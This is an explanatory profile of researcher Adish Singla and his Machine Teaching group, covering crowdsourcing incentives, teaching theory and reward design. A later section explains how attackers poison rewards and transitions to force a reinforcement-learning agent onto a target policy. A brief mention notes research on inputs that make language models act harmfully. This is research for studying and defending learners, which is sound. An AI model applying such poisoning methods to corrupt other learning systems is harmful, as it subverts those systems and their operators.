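# Adish Singla: from crowdsourcing research at ETH Zurich to the Machine Teaching group at MPI-SWS

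## Who is Adish Singla, and what is the Machine Teaching group?

Adish Singla is a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany, where he leads the Machine Teaching group. Machine teaching is the study of how to choose the examples, rewards or tasks that lead a given learner to a target the teacher already knows. The group studies both human learners and computer programs that learn. Its work includes theorems about how few examples a teacher needs, attacks that corrupt a learning algorithm's training, and software that writes hints for people learning to program. Before machine teaching, Singla worked on web search and then on crowdsourcing, the practice of splitting a job into small tasks that many people do online, for pay or as volunteers.

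### Education, Bing and Zurich

Singla took his bachelor's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and his master's at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. The oldest entry in *Adish Singla*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, is Singla and Weber (2009), *Camera brand congruence in the Flickr social graph*. He and Ingmar Weber crawled part of the friendship network on the photo-sharing site Flickr, covering 3.9 million users and 67 million links between them. They asked whether people are more likely to use a camera brand their friends use, and whether they tend to switch brands when a friend does.

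Before his doctorate, he was a Senior Development Lead at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. He held the post for over three years according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Adish Singla to join MPI-SWS as tenure-track faculty*, and for four according to Facebook Research, which later gave him a fellowship. Neither source gives dates. Microsoft gave him two internal prizes, the Microsoft Research Tech Transfer Award and the Gold Star Award.

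His published work from these years is about what a search company can learn from its users' behaviour, and he wrote most of it with Ryen White of Microsoft Research. A click on a search result is weak evidence that the page answers the query. Singla and White's *Sampling High-Quality Clicks from Noisy Click Data* (2010) describes a way to filter out the less reliable clicks. In their browser logs from early 2009, 90% of the 206 million pairs of a query and a clicked page rested on a single click. Their filter relied mainly on query entropy, a measure of how widely the clicks for one query scatter over different pages. They kept queries with little scatter if the searcher also seemed to find the page useful or the query matched the page's title or address. This left 15% of the data, which still covered 43% of the test queries, and precision against human judges' ratings rose from 42.5 to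 51.2 on a scale of 100. Crowdsourcing also involves getting usable judgements from many unreliable ones, so his later change of field was probably smaller than it looks.

He and White also studied search trails, the chains of pages that people visit after a query. In *Studying Trailfinding Algorithms for Enhanced Web Search* (2010), Singla, White and Huang compared ways of picking one good trail to show the user, and found trails that did better than those most users follow. In *Finding Our Way on the Web* (2011), White and Singla looked at the pages between a trail's first click and its final destination.

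According to dblp, Singla's five papers with Eric Horvitz, another Microsoft researcher, date from 2014 and 2015, when Singla was a doctoral student. White co-wrote four of them. Two of the five continue the search work, on how to tell apart several people who search from the same device. The other three deal with privacy, gathering information in networks, and hiring teams of crowd workers. Singla's doctoral supervisor also co-wrote the papers on networks and hiring teams.

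Andreas Krause supervised Singla's thesis, *Learning and Incentives in Crowd-Powered Systems*, in his Learning and Adaptive Systems group at ETH Zurich. The thesis is dated 2016 on dblp and 2017 in the Machine Teaching group's publication list at MPI-SWS. Singla and Krause published their first joint papers in 2013. A Facebook Fellowship in machine learning supported Singla for part of his doctorate. According to Facebook Research's summary of the project, he studied how to learn what people can do and what would motivate them, while also putting that knowledge to use. The applications included bike sharing and training the crowd itself.

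MPI-SWS hired Singla on the tenure track from 1 October 2017. The institute belongs to the Max Planck Society, Germany's main organisation for basic research, and its faculty run their own teams and may teach at universities. According to a September 2017 job advertisement in MPI-SWS's *News 2017* (2017), new tenure-track staff were appointed for five years, with a possible extension to seven after an evaluation in the fourth year, and were evaluated for tenure in the sixth. If Singla had the same terms, his tenure evaluation fell between October 2022 and September 2023. His staff page, MPI-SWS's *Adish Singla*, now lists him as tenured faculty but doesn't give the year he received tenure. He has also held a Starting Grant from the European Research Council since 2022, and ELLIS's *Adish Singla* lists him as a Scholar of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

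### Learning and teaching a threshold

Introductions to machine teaching usually compare it with ordinary machine learning on the same small problem. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a line from 0 to 1 with a cut-off somewhere on it. Every point below the cut-off is labelled "no" and every other point is labelled "yes". The learner has to find the cut-off to within some error, say 0.01.

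A learner that gets random examples needs about 100 of them to locate the cut-off to within about 0.01. With n random points on the line, the typical gap between neighbours is 1/n, and the examples show only that the cut-off lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". A learner that can choose its own questions needs only seven. Each time, it asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval and discards the half that cannot contain the cut-off, so after seven questions the interval is 1/128 long.

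A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples. If the cut-off is at 0.3, the teacher shows 0.295 with the label "no" and 0.305 with the label "yes", and any learner that fits both has to put its cut-off between them. If the allowed error shrinks to 0.001, the random learner needs about 1,000 examples and the questioner about 10, but the teacher still needs two.

It may seem odd to teach something that one already knows to a machine that one could simply program. Zhu and colleagues answer that often the teacher has no way into the learner except through data. A geologist who can sort rocks has the right boundaries in her head and cannot copy them into a student's, so she has to pick rocks to show. An attacker who wants a spam filter to let certain messages through cannot edit the filter, but can send it emails that shift its threshold. Mathematically these are the same problem:

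$$\min_{D,\hat\theta}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta)+\eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat\theta=\text{MachineLearning}(D)$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples the teacher picks, and $\hat\theta$ is what the learner learns from them. The teaching risk measures how far $\hat\theta$ falls short of what the teacher wants, the teaching cost is typically the number of examples, and the weight $\eta$ sets the trade-off between the two. The constraint matters most, because the teacher has to take the learner's algorithm as given and choose examples to suit it.

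In a regression example from the same overview, with numbers added here, the teacher wants to convey the line y = 2x. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, one example on the line is enough, such as x = 1, y = 2. Given the same example, a learner that uses ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero, would settle on y = x (with a penalty weight of 1). The teacher can still succeed with one example, but it has to be off the line, such as x = 1, y = 4. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher who may attach any label to any example a "lying teacher", and remark that this may raise ethical questions in education.

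Some problems take more examples to teach than the threshold problem. In his summer-school lecture *Machine Teaching*, Singla (2019) gives a case with four pictures and five possible rules. Four of the rules each accept a different picture, and the fifth rejects all four pictures. To teach one of the first four rules, the teacher only has to show the picture it accepts. To teach the fifth, the teacher has to show all four pictures, because leaving one out would leave another rule possible. The teaching dimension of a problem is the number of examples that its hardest rule requires, which is four in this case and two for the threshold problem.

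Finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard in general, so no known method is both fast and always right. But each example rules out some of the wrong hypotheses, and later examples rule out fewer new ones. A greedy teacher, who at each step shows the example that rules out the most remaining hypotheses, therefore never needs more than the smallest possible number of examples times the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

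All of this assumes a learner that draws every valid inference and forgets nothing. In the lecture, Singla turned the threshold into a task for people, who have to tell weevils from Vespula wasps in pictures where the only relevant difference is the level of contrast. The optimal lesson is one weevil and one wasp from either side of the boundary, but no one would learn the rule from those two pictures. People make noisy inferences, forget, and get bored, and they may not see the pictures in terms of contrast. Singla said the two-example lesson suits poisoning attacks better than education. This seems right, and it helps explain why one group works on both. The idealized theory applies most directly to machines, including machines under attack, while teaching people requires a better model of the learner.

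The learner is often a reinforcement-learning (RL) agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. The rule it uses to pick an action in each state is called its policy. Teaching the agent means getting it to adopt a particular policy. Instead of labelled examples, the teacher may use demonstrations or adjust the rewards. A designer can use these methods to help the agent learn faster, but an attacker can also use them to teach it the wrong thing.

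### The group and its members

MPI-SWS describes the group's topics as machine teaching, educational technology, learning sciences, human creativity and human computation. MPI-SWS's *Group Members* lists nine doctoral students, two postdoctoral researchers and two research assistants besides Singla. Liina Malva, a postdoctoral researcher, is also a special education teacher, and Olga Khodyreva, a research assistant, also teaches programming. Malva has written several papers with the doctoral student Ahana Ghosh on visual programming at the elementary-school level. The other postdoctoral researcher is Alkis Gotovos, whose name MPI-SWS also spells "Gkotovos" in *Alkis Gkotovos*.

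The member list has no date, and at least one entry is outdated. It lists Rati Devidze as a doctoral student, but Devidze has since finished. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2025), the resulting thesis, was posted in March 2025. Devidze is now an engineer at minds.ai, applying reinforcement learning to the running of semiconductor plants.

At last report, Ghosh was close to finishing the doctorate, having presented a thesis proposal in Saarbrücken on 20 May 2025 (Ghosh 2025, *Quizzes in Elementary-Level Visual Programming*). In 2019 the group won a Microsoft Research scholarship that funds one doctoral student, for a project on partnerships between people and machines, and Ghosh belongs to that year's intake of the programme. George Tzannetos, who worked in industry as a data scientist and computer vision engineer before joining, designs curricula for RL agents,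 which order tasks so that an agent learns with fewer attempts. Tzannetos has recently applied the idea to making large language models cheaper to run.

Four more students work mainly on programming education. Tung Phung studies automatic hints. Victor-Alexandru Pădurean, whom CS@Max Planck lists as one of its doctoral students, studies how to generate tasks and debugging exercises automatically. Manh Hung Nguyen uses language models to imitate students. Chao Wen has built tests of how well models solve children's programming puzzles and has since moved towards creative work that people and models do together.

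The remaining two, Andi Nika and Jonathan Nöther, have Goran Radanovic as a second adviser. Nika, a mathematics graduate of the University of Tirana, belongs to both advisers' groups and works on the theory of reinforcement learning when someone has corrupted the data. Nöther's recent papers are about finding inputs that make language models and AI agents behave harmfully.

It is hard to tell from outside how many of these people are still in Saarbrücken. All of them except Khodyreva and Devidze have a 2025 paper with Singla in dblp, which is consistent with their still being there, but papers often come out after people have left. The evidence is stronger for Phung, whom MPI-SWS's *News* lists among the institute's researchers in its report of a 2026 best paper award that Phung and Singla won with colleagues elsewhere.

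The group teaches at Saarland University, and its course titles roughly reflect how its interests have changed. Singla taught a seminar on machine teaching in the winter of 2019/2020, according to MPI-SWS's *News 2019* (2019). In October 2023 the group taught a course on reinforcement learning with large language models. It then taught seminars on generative AI for education in April 2024 and September 2025, with a lecture course on generative AI between them, and a seminar on generative AI for creativity in April 2026. The events it helps run have changed similarly, from a workshop on generative AI for education at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 to a workshop and a tutorial on people and AI doing creative work together in 2026.

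### Collaborators

Radanovic is the closest of them, and he worked with Singla well before they were colleagues. *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information* (Radanovic, 2016), his EPFL thesis under Boi Faltings, is on a subject close to Singla's. Krause and David Parkes of Harvard were among its examiners, and Radanovic then went to Harvard as a postdoc with Parkes. By the time he joined MPI-SWS as a research group leader on 16 September 2019, he and Singla had already published one paper with Krause and Faltings on gathering information from crowds, and another with Parkes and Devidze on agents that learn to collaborate.

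Radanovic leads his own group at the institute, which studies systems of several agents with their own interests. In January 2022 he won a place in the German Science Foundation's Emmy Noether Programme, which funds an independent group for six years. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Goran Radanovic receives Emmy Noether Award* gives the two aims of his project as robustness, meaning that a system copes with adversaries and uncertainty, and accountability, meaning that it can give an account of its behaviour. The robustness aim overlaps heavily with the Machine Teaching group's work on poisoning, much of which he co-authored.

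Xiaojin Zhu, who also publishes as Jerry Zhu, was at the University of Wisconsin–Madison when he and Singla wrote the 2018 overview with Sandra Zilles and Anna Rafferty. Zhu and Singla's joint papers run to 2024 and include most of the early ones on poisoning RL agents. Singla and Yuxin Chen share an interest in the theory of teaching. In a 2018 paper, they studied when a teacher gains anything by watching the learner's progress before choosing the next example. In the threshold problem the teacher gains nothing, since the same two examples work for every learner that fits its data.

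Sebastian Tschiatschek has written papers with Singla since Singla was a doctoral student, and on a wider range of subjects than most other co-authors. Their first papers, with Krause, were on crowdsourcing and on learning users' preferences. Later ones are about how to teach agents that infer the purpose of a task from demonstrations, and about quizzes and simulated students for programming courses.

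Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez heads the Human-Centric Machine Learning group at MPI-SWS. He and Singla have written about using readers' reports to detect fake news, about teaching learners who forget, and about when a machine should hand control to a human.

Jiarui Gan was a postdoctoral researcher at the institute. Singla wrote "Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making" with Gan, Radanovic and Rupak Majumdar. The paper is about how someone with private information can steer another party's decisions over time by choosing what to reveal. MPI-SWS's *News 2022* (2022) reported that it received an honourable mention for the outstanding paper award at the 2022 AAAI conference, which accepted 1,370 papers. Gan is now a lecturer at Oxford and won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council in 2025 for work on algorithms for coordination between principals and agents.

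## What did his doctoral work find about paying and teaching crowds?

In his thesis, *Learning and Incentives in Crowd-Powered Systems*, Singla had to learn what crowd workers can do and what payment they want while spending the budget. An organiser who spends too little on learning this may settle on a bad price, but spending too much leaves little for the work. Workers may also have reasons to misstate what they want, so according to the project summary from Facebook Research, the payment rules must also make it in their interest to be honest.

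### Learning what to pay

In *Truthful Incentives in Crowdsourcing Tasks using Regret Minimization Mechanisms*, Singla and Krause (2013) consider a requester who wants as many small tasks done as possible on a fixed budget. Each worker has a private cost, the lowest payment they would accept. Workers arrive one at a time, and each gets one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

A posted price of this kind is truthful, meaning that workers gain nothing by misstating the lowest price they would accept. The requester sets the price before the worker answers, so the answer can't change it. A worker whose cost is 20 cents does best to accept 25 cents and refuse 15. An auction can also be truthful if the price each worker gets doesn't depend on that worker's own bid. But workers in an auction have to state their cost, which they may not know or may not trust the requester with, while a posted price only requires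 a yes or no.

Suppose a requester has $100 and 1,000 workers, and 40% of them would accept 25 cents. At that price, the requester can buy 400 tasks and spend the whole budget. If only 10% would accept 15 cents, offering 15 cents would buy 100 tasks and leave $85 unspent. At 50 cents, the budget covers only 200 tasks, however many workers would accept. In general, if $F(p)$ is the share of workers who would accept price $p$, $B$ is the budget and $N$ is the number of workers, the best single price maximises the smaller of $F(p)$ and $B/(Np)$.

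The requester doesn't know $F$ and has to learn it from acceptances and refusals. Singla and Krause treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to divide coins between trying out slot machines and playing the best one so far. Here each machine is a price. Their algorithm, BP-UCB, uses a grid of prices, each a fixed percentage above the last, and gives price $p_i$ the score

$$\min\left\{F_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_i}},\ \frac{B}{N p_i}\right\}$$

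where $F_i$ is the acceptance rate so far at that price, $N_i$ is how often the algorithm has offered it, and $t$ is the number of offers overall. It then offers the price with the highest score. The square root is a bonus for prices that the algorithm has rarely tried. After 1,000 offers the bonus is 0.53 for a price tried 50 times and 0.17 for one tried 500 times. The other term, $B/(Np_i)$, caps the score of high prices. Without the cap, a standard bandit algorithm would settle on the highest price, which nearly everyone accepts, and soon run out of money.

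The algorithm's regret is the number of tasks it loses compared with offering the best single price from the start. It loses tasks when workers refuse low offers, when it overpays, and when the best price falls between two prices on the grid. Singla and Krause prove that, for a given grid, the loss from refusals grows at most logarithmically with the budget and the loss from overpaying stays below a constant. Their bound on the loss from the grid itself is proportional to the budget, so they make the grid finer as the budget grows and conclude that regret per dollar goes to zero.

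This last step seems to have a gap. A finer grid has more prices to try and smaller differences between them, which raises the bounds on the other two losses, and the short proof doesn't account for this. The conclusion probably still holds if the grid gets finer more slowly, but then total regret would grow faster than the logarithm of the budget.

To get realistic costs, Singla and Krause surveyed 1,200 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They asked what monthly payment people would want for showing banner ads on their social-network homepage. About 72% were willing to take part, and their median price was $25. In simulations with costs drawn from these answers, BP-UCB got over 180% more tasks done than the leading earlier posted-price mechanism. With artificial, evenly spread costs, the gain was over 150%. Singla and Krause had tuned the earlier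 mechanism by hand because its recommended settings didn't work in practice.

But the algorithm never made an offer to a real worker. The respondents named a price for an imaginary job and had nothing to lose by naming a high one. The theory also assumes that workers' costs come from one unchanging distribution. The survey gives some reason to doubt this, since the average price people named was $55 for July 2010 and $90 for July 2012. BP-UCB still did well when the simulated workers arrived in the order they had joined their social network. With the artificial costs, every mechanism did poorly when the cheapest workers came first.

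### Paying cyclists to walk

Bike-sharing stations run empty or fill up because more people ride in some directions than in others, so operators send trucks to move the bikes back. In *Incentivizing Users for Balancing Bike Sharing Systems* (2015), Singla, Santoni and colleagues tried paying riders to do part of this work. They worked with MVGmeinRad, the operator in Mainz, Germany.

When a rider opens the phone app to get a bike, the app reports the rider's location, and the system assumes the rider would normally go to the nearest station. It looks for stations within walking distance that are full or about to be, and offers the rider money to take a bike from the closest one. For a rider returning a bike, it looks for empty stations instead. If the rider's normal station already qualifies, the rider gets no offer. In simulations, this rule made the system over 50% more efficient because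 it avoids paying people for what they would have done anyway.

The rule also gives riders a reason to lie about where they are or where they are going. The phone's location data largely solves this for pickups. For returns, riders declare their own destination, and Singla and colleagues could only suggest inferring it from past trips. Riders also use the system repeatedly, unlike the workers in the 2013 model, so a regular customer could refuse low offers in the hope of pushing the price up. Singla and colleagues answer that one rider has too little influence on the price, which is plausible for a city-wide system but less so for a small one.

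The simulation used records from Boston's Hubway scheme, with 95 stations, 694 bikes and 552,030 rentals, and a survey of riders in Mainz about how far they would walk and for how much. Roughly 20% of respondents were unwilling to walk further, and a similar share would not take part at any price. A version of BP-UCB whose budget was renewed every two hours set the payments, and it found a nearly optimal price in less than a simulated day. Singla and colleagues measured the share of potential customers who could get a bike or a free dock when they needed one. With a €300 budget, payments raised this share more than trucks alone did once 20% of riders took part. Using both worked best, because trucks can move bikes across the city while riders balance the numbers at neighbouring stations.

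In the live trial, which ran for 30 days and covered only pickups, riders accepted about 60% of the offers. Acceptance fell as the distance to the other station grew, much as the survey had predicted. Most participants received five payments or fewer, while a few received more than 50.

This is good evidence that people will walk for money, and that their survey answers were roughly honest. The trial did not test the learning algorithm, because there were too few participants for it to learn from. Singla and colleagues instead used a price they calculated from the survey. They also don't report whether the trial left fewer stations empty or full, so the evidence of a benefit to the service comes from the simulation.

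### Teaching workers to label pictures

Paying workers the right price doesn't help much if they can't do the task. Requesters who buy image labels usually deal with mistakes by combining several people's answers or by checking workers on questions with known answers. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) tried teaching the workers first. The requester needs correct labels only for a small teaching set, and hopes that workers who learn to label it will also do well on new images.

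In their model, each worker holds a hypothesis, a rule for telling two kinds of picture apart. The worker sees a picture, guesses, and then finds out the correct label. After a correct guess the worker keeps the rule. After a wrong one the worker draws a new rule at random, and is more likely to draw rules that fit the pictures so far. Each rule $h$ starts with some weight, and whenever it mislabels a picture $x$, its weight is multiplied by

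$$P(y\mid h,x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,h(x)\,y}}$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, +1 or −1. The sign of $h(x)$ is the label the rule gives, and its absolute value is the rule's confidence. A low-confidence mistake roughly halves the rule's weight, and a high-confidence one cuts it much further. $\alpha$ sets how much mistakes count. If $\alpha$ is extremely large, the worker becomes the ideal learner of the classical theory, who drops a rule after one mistake.

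Suppose there are three equally likely rules. One is correct, one mislabels 50% of the pictures, and one mislabels 30%. The worker's expected error is (0 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.27. The teacher then shows a picture that both wrong rules mislabel, which cuts each of their weights to a fifth. The relative weights are now 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the expected error is (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3)/1.4, or about 0.11. If the next picture can be mislabeled by only one of the wrong rules, again cutting that rule's weight to a fifth, the teacher should choose a picture that the rule with the 50% error rate mislabels. This lowers the expected error to 0.06, compared with 0.09 for the other choice.

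Finding the smallest set of pictures that brings the expected error below a target $\epsilon$ is NP-hard, as it is with ideal learners, so the paper's algorithm, STRICT, chooses pictures greedily. At each step it takes the picture that removes the most weight from wrong rules, counting each rule's weight in proportion to its error rate. It doesn't rescale the weights to add up to one, which preserves the diminishing returns that greedy teaching relies on.

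Singla and colleagues prove that STRICT reaches the target error after at most

$$\mathrm{OPT}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}P_0\,\epsilon\right)\cdot\log\frac{1}{P_0\,\epsilon}$$

pictures, where $P_0$ is the starting weight of the correct rule and $\mathrm{OPT}(e)$ is the smallest number of pictures that brings the error down to $e$. With the three rules above and a target of 0.1, STRICT needs at most 3.4 times as many pictures as the best possible teacher would need to reach 0.017. The guarantee gets much weaker when there are many rules. One of the experiments used 339, and if these were equally likely, the comparison would be with a teacher who has to reach an error of 0.00015.

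The experiments on Mechanical Turk used three tasks. Workers had to tell apart two invented insects (the weevils and wasps of Singla's 2019 lecture, here differing in head size as well as contrast), separate butterflies from moths, or spot an endangered woodpecker among similar species. After the lesson they labelled 10 new pictures, or 16 in the woodpecker task, without feedback. Singla and colleagues compared STRICT with no teaching, with randomly chosen pictures, and with a classical teacher that assumes ideal learners. They show the error rates only in charts, but give these p-values for STRICT's advantage:

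| Task | Workers | Against no teaching | Against the classical teacher | Against random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented insects | 780 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Butterflies and moths | 300 | 0.01 | not given | not given |
| Woodpeckers | 520 | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Teaching clearly helped, and longer lessons from STRICT helped more. It is less certain that choosing the pictures cleverly works better than choosing them at random. The insect task had 13 groups of 60 workers, presumably one without teaching and four lesson lengths for each of the three teaching methods. The tests between methods compare group averages for lessons of equal length, so they probably rest on about four pairs.

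The classical teacher began with hard pictures close to the boundary, since an ideal learner gets the most from those. STRICT began with easy pictures and moved to harder ones. This order followed from the assumption that learners make mistakes and wasn't explicitly programmed. STRICT also doesn't need the exact value of $\alpha$, which describes how much mistakes count for a given worker. With simulated learners, it did as well with any value between 1 and 5 as with the true one.

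The teaching method needs a list of the rules that workers might be using. For the butterflies, 60 workers first labelled 160 pictures, and software inferred a rule for each worker from the answers. For the woodpeckers, the list contained every rule based on one or two of 13 visible features, such as a red crown, plus the correct rule, which used three. Sprint (2015), in seminar slides titled *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd To Classify*, asked whether the method's requirements are realistic, including that the list contain a rule that labels everything correctly. In the experiments, Singla and colleagues met that requirement by removing the few teaching pictures that their chosen rule got wrong. A requester could do the same, but workers would then never see the exceptions during the lesson.

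The experiments test whether the lessons work, but not whether workers change their minds in the way the model describes, and later work suggests that this description isn't quite right. In the 2014 model, a worker who drops a rule may jump to any other, however different. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, asked people to adjust a rectangle on a grid so that it contained the green cells and left out the blue ones, and modelled them as preferring small adjustments to starting afresh. If people learn like this, their next rule depends on their current one, and a teacher can gain a lot by checking what the learner now believes. In one of the problems they analysed, teaching without checking multiplies the number of examples needed by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the learner's first guess. STRICT fixes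 its whole lesson in advance, which makes it easier to run on a crowdsourcing site but gives up this advantage.

In a March 2018 talk at the University of Wisconsin, *Machine Teaching: Towards more realistic student models*, Singla said that most existing machine teaching algorithms covered only "simple, idealistic settings". He considered them too simple for the two uses he had in mind, training volunteers to monitor wildlife and teaching surgery to medical students on simulators. He proposed modelling students who have limited computing power and students who prefer some hypotheses to others.

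### Advisers who are still learning

People also learn without being taught, which causes trouble for algorithms that rely on their advice. *Learning to Interact with Learning Agents* (Singla, Hassani and Krause, 2018) studies a program that repeatedly picks one of several experts, follows the expert's recommendation and incurs some loss. In the paper's example, a website chooses which discount coupons to show from several marketplaces. The marketplaces are also learning what customers like, but each learns only when the website picks its coupon.

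The standard algorithm for choosing among experts is EXP3. It picks experts at random in proportion to their weights, and lowers an expert's weight after a loss. Over $T$ rounds, its regret compared with the best expert grows only like $\sqrt{T}$. But this guarantee covers only the recommendations the experts actually made, so it doesn't account for how good an expert would have become with more practice. If the best expert learns slowly, it does badly at first, so the algorithm picks it less often and it has fewer chances to improve.

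Singla and colleagues prove that in some cases every algorithm does worse than the best expert would have done with all the feedback, by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (Singla, Hassani and Krause, 2017), an earlier version of the work from ETH Zurich, sketches such a case. One expert learns to choose between two actions, and the other always recommends a third. In one of three possible sequences of losses, the algorithm ignores the learning expert early on, for about a twelfth of all rounds. Because that expert missed this feedback, it recommends the wrong action for almost all of the last twelfth. This happens even if the algorithm knows exactly how the experts learn and sees the losses of all three actions.

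The proposed remedy lets the algorithm sometimes withhold feedback from the expert it picks. Suppose it picks one expert 90% of the time and the other 10%. If it passes on feedback to the first only one time in nine, and always to the second, both learn in 10% of rounds, and neither falls behind because of early bad luck. This slows learning. When the experts use common learning algorithms, the bound on regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$. In 2017 Singla and colleagues left open whether a better method could reach $\sqrt{T}$.

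Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight* names citizen-science volunteers as an example of such learning experts. A project could easily withhold feedback from them, since it decides whether to tell them the right answer. But the guarantee also requires that an expert who gets feedback in one round out of ten does about as well over 1,000 rounds as it would over 100 rounds with feedback every time. Singla and colleagues proved that a broad family of learning algorithms meets this condition. Volunteers may not meet it, because people forget between lessons.

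## How did teaching lead to work on reward design and poisoning attacks?

When the learner is an RL agent, a helpful teacher and an attacker both have a target policy and look for rewards that lead the agent to it, usually changing as little as they can. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors include Singla and Zhu, studies the attacker's side of this problem.

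Suppose an agent has two actions, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and an attacker wants B's reward to be 0.1 higher than A's. The difference between the rewards has to shift by 1.1. To keep the largest single change as small as possible, the attacker splits the shift evenly, lowering A's reward by 0.55 to 0.45 and raising B's by 0.55 to 0.55. An attacker who can't change B's reward has to lower A's by the full 1.1, to −0.1.

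### Attacks on the learning environment

Most tasks have many states, and an action then affects both the immediate reward and where the agent goes next. Rakhsha and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_R\ \|R-\bar R\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(\pi_\dagger)\ge\rho(\pi)+\epsilon\ \text{ for every other policy }\pi$$

where $\bar R$ lists the original rewards, $R$ lists the altered ones, $\pi_\dagger$ is the attacker's target policy, and $\rho$ is the average reward per step that a policy earns under $R$. The choice of $p$ determines how the individual changes add up. With $p=1$ the cost is their sum, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest of them. The attacker knows the whole environment but not the agent's learning algorithm, only that the agent will learn to do well on the rewards it sees.

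With 100 states and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{30}$, which is far too many to check one by one. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the target only has to beat its neighbours by $\epsilon$. These are the policies that differ from it in a single state, and here there are 100 of them. To prove this, they start with any other policy and switch it to the target's action in one state at a time. Some switch always leaves the score at least as high, so the process ends at a neighbour that scores at least as well as the original policy. If the target beats that neighbour by $\epsilon$, it also beats the original policy by at least $\epsilon$.

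This makes the cheapest attack on rewards easy to compute. Such an attack always exists, whatever the target policy, and its cost lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\chi\|_\infty\ \le\ \|R-\bar R\|_p\ \le\ \|\chi\|_p$$

For each action the target policy avoids, $\chi$ is how far that action's reward would have to fall if the attacker changed only the rewards of such actions. $\alpha$ measures how little the agent's choices affect where it goes next. It is 1 if they have no effect and 0 if different choices can lead to entirely different places. The example with A and B has only one state, so $\alpha=1$. With $\chi=1.1$ for A and $p=\infty$, the bounds are 0.55 and 1.1. The even split meets the lower bound, and cutting only A's reward meets the upper one. The bounds are much looser in the paper's test environments, where an action moves the agent in the intended direction 90%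 of the time and to a random state otherwise. This makes $\alpha$ 0.1, so the upper bound is 20 times the lower one.

Sometimes it is easier for an attacker to change which state follows an action than to change the reward. In inventory management, for example, supply and demand determine the next state, and an attacker may be able to influence them. The attacker tries to make actions outside the target policy lead to a bad state more often. This isn't always possible. If every state gives the same reward, it makes no difference where the agent ends up.

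In the longer journal version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can change rewards and transitions together. In simulations with four and nine states, attacking both could require much smaller changes than attacking only one. In the four-state environment, changing transitions alone failed when the attacker wanted a margin above 0.75. With 100 states, finding the best attack on rewards took 0.6 seconds, while finding an approximate solution for the joint attack took 273 seconds.

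The attack that requires the least change is different if the attacker alters each reward as the agent receives it, instead of altering the environment beforehand. With the even split between A and B, the attacker has to change the reward by 0.55 every time the agent takes B, which the agent will keep doing forever. Cutting A by 1.1 is a larger change each time, but it is needed only when the agent tries A, and the agent soon learns not to. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that this kind of attack works on any agent whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. The average change per step and the share of steps on which the agent departs from the target both go to zero. They do so faster if the agent has lower regret, so the guarantee is stronger against agents that learn well.

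In the simulations, both averages kept falling when the agent used a low-regret algorithm. They levelled off when it used Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, because the agent kept exploring at a constant rate. Rakhsha and colleagues leave open which learning algorithms are most vulnerable.

Someone who can't change rewards or transitions may still control what the other party knows. Suppose a toll road is clear on 30% of days, and drivers take it only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be clear. The road's owner runs an app that tracks the traffic. If the app gives no information, nobody takes the road, and if it always reports the traffic truthfully, drivers take the road on 30% of days. But if it recommends the road on every clear day and on three sevenths of the others, it recommends the road on 60% of days. Half of those days are clear, so drivers follow the advice. Economists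 call this Bayesian persuasion. "Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making", Singla's 2022 paper with Gan and others, extends the problem to a series of decisions.

### Rewards that help an agent learn

Unlike an attacker, a helpful teacher must ensure that any policy that is best under the new rewards was also best under the old ones. Teachers change the rewards because many tasks give a reward only at the end, and in the worst case, the time an agent needs to learn such a task grows exponentially with the delay. A teacher can add rewards along the way, but badly chosen ones may mislead the agent. For example, an agent that gets a point at every checkpoint may learn to circle around one of them.

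Potential-based reward shaping is the classic way to avoid this. In its strongest form, the teacher computes the long-run value of every state, then penalizes each action by how much value it loses compared with the best one. Suppose a corridor ends in a reward of 1, and a reward is worth 10% less for each step the agent waits. Three steps from the end, the agent now gets 0 for stepping forward and −0.15 for stepping back. The best action in every state is the one with the highest immediate reward, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. But nearly every state now has its own rewards, which makes them hard for a person to read or check.

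In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) look for a compromise. The teacher limits how many states besides the goal may have rewards, then looks for the most informative rewards within that limit that still preserve the best policy. They measure how informative the rewards are by how far the best action is ahead of the others when only the next few steps' rewards count, and they repeat this for several numbers of steps. In their main example of such a measure, the best action's lead counts only up to its true long-run size, so the teacher gains nothing by exaggerating it.

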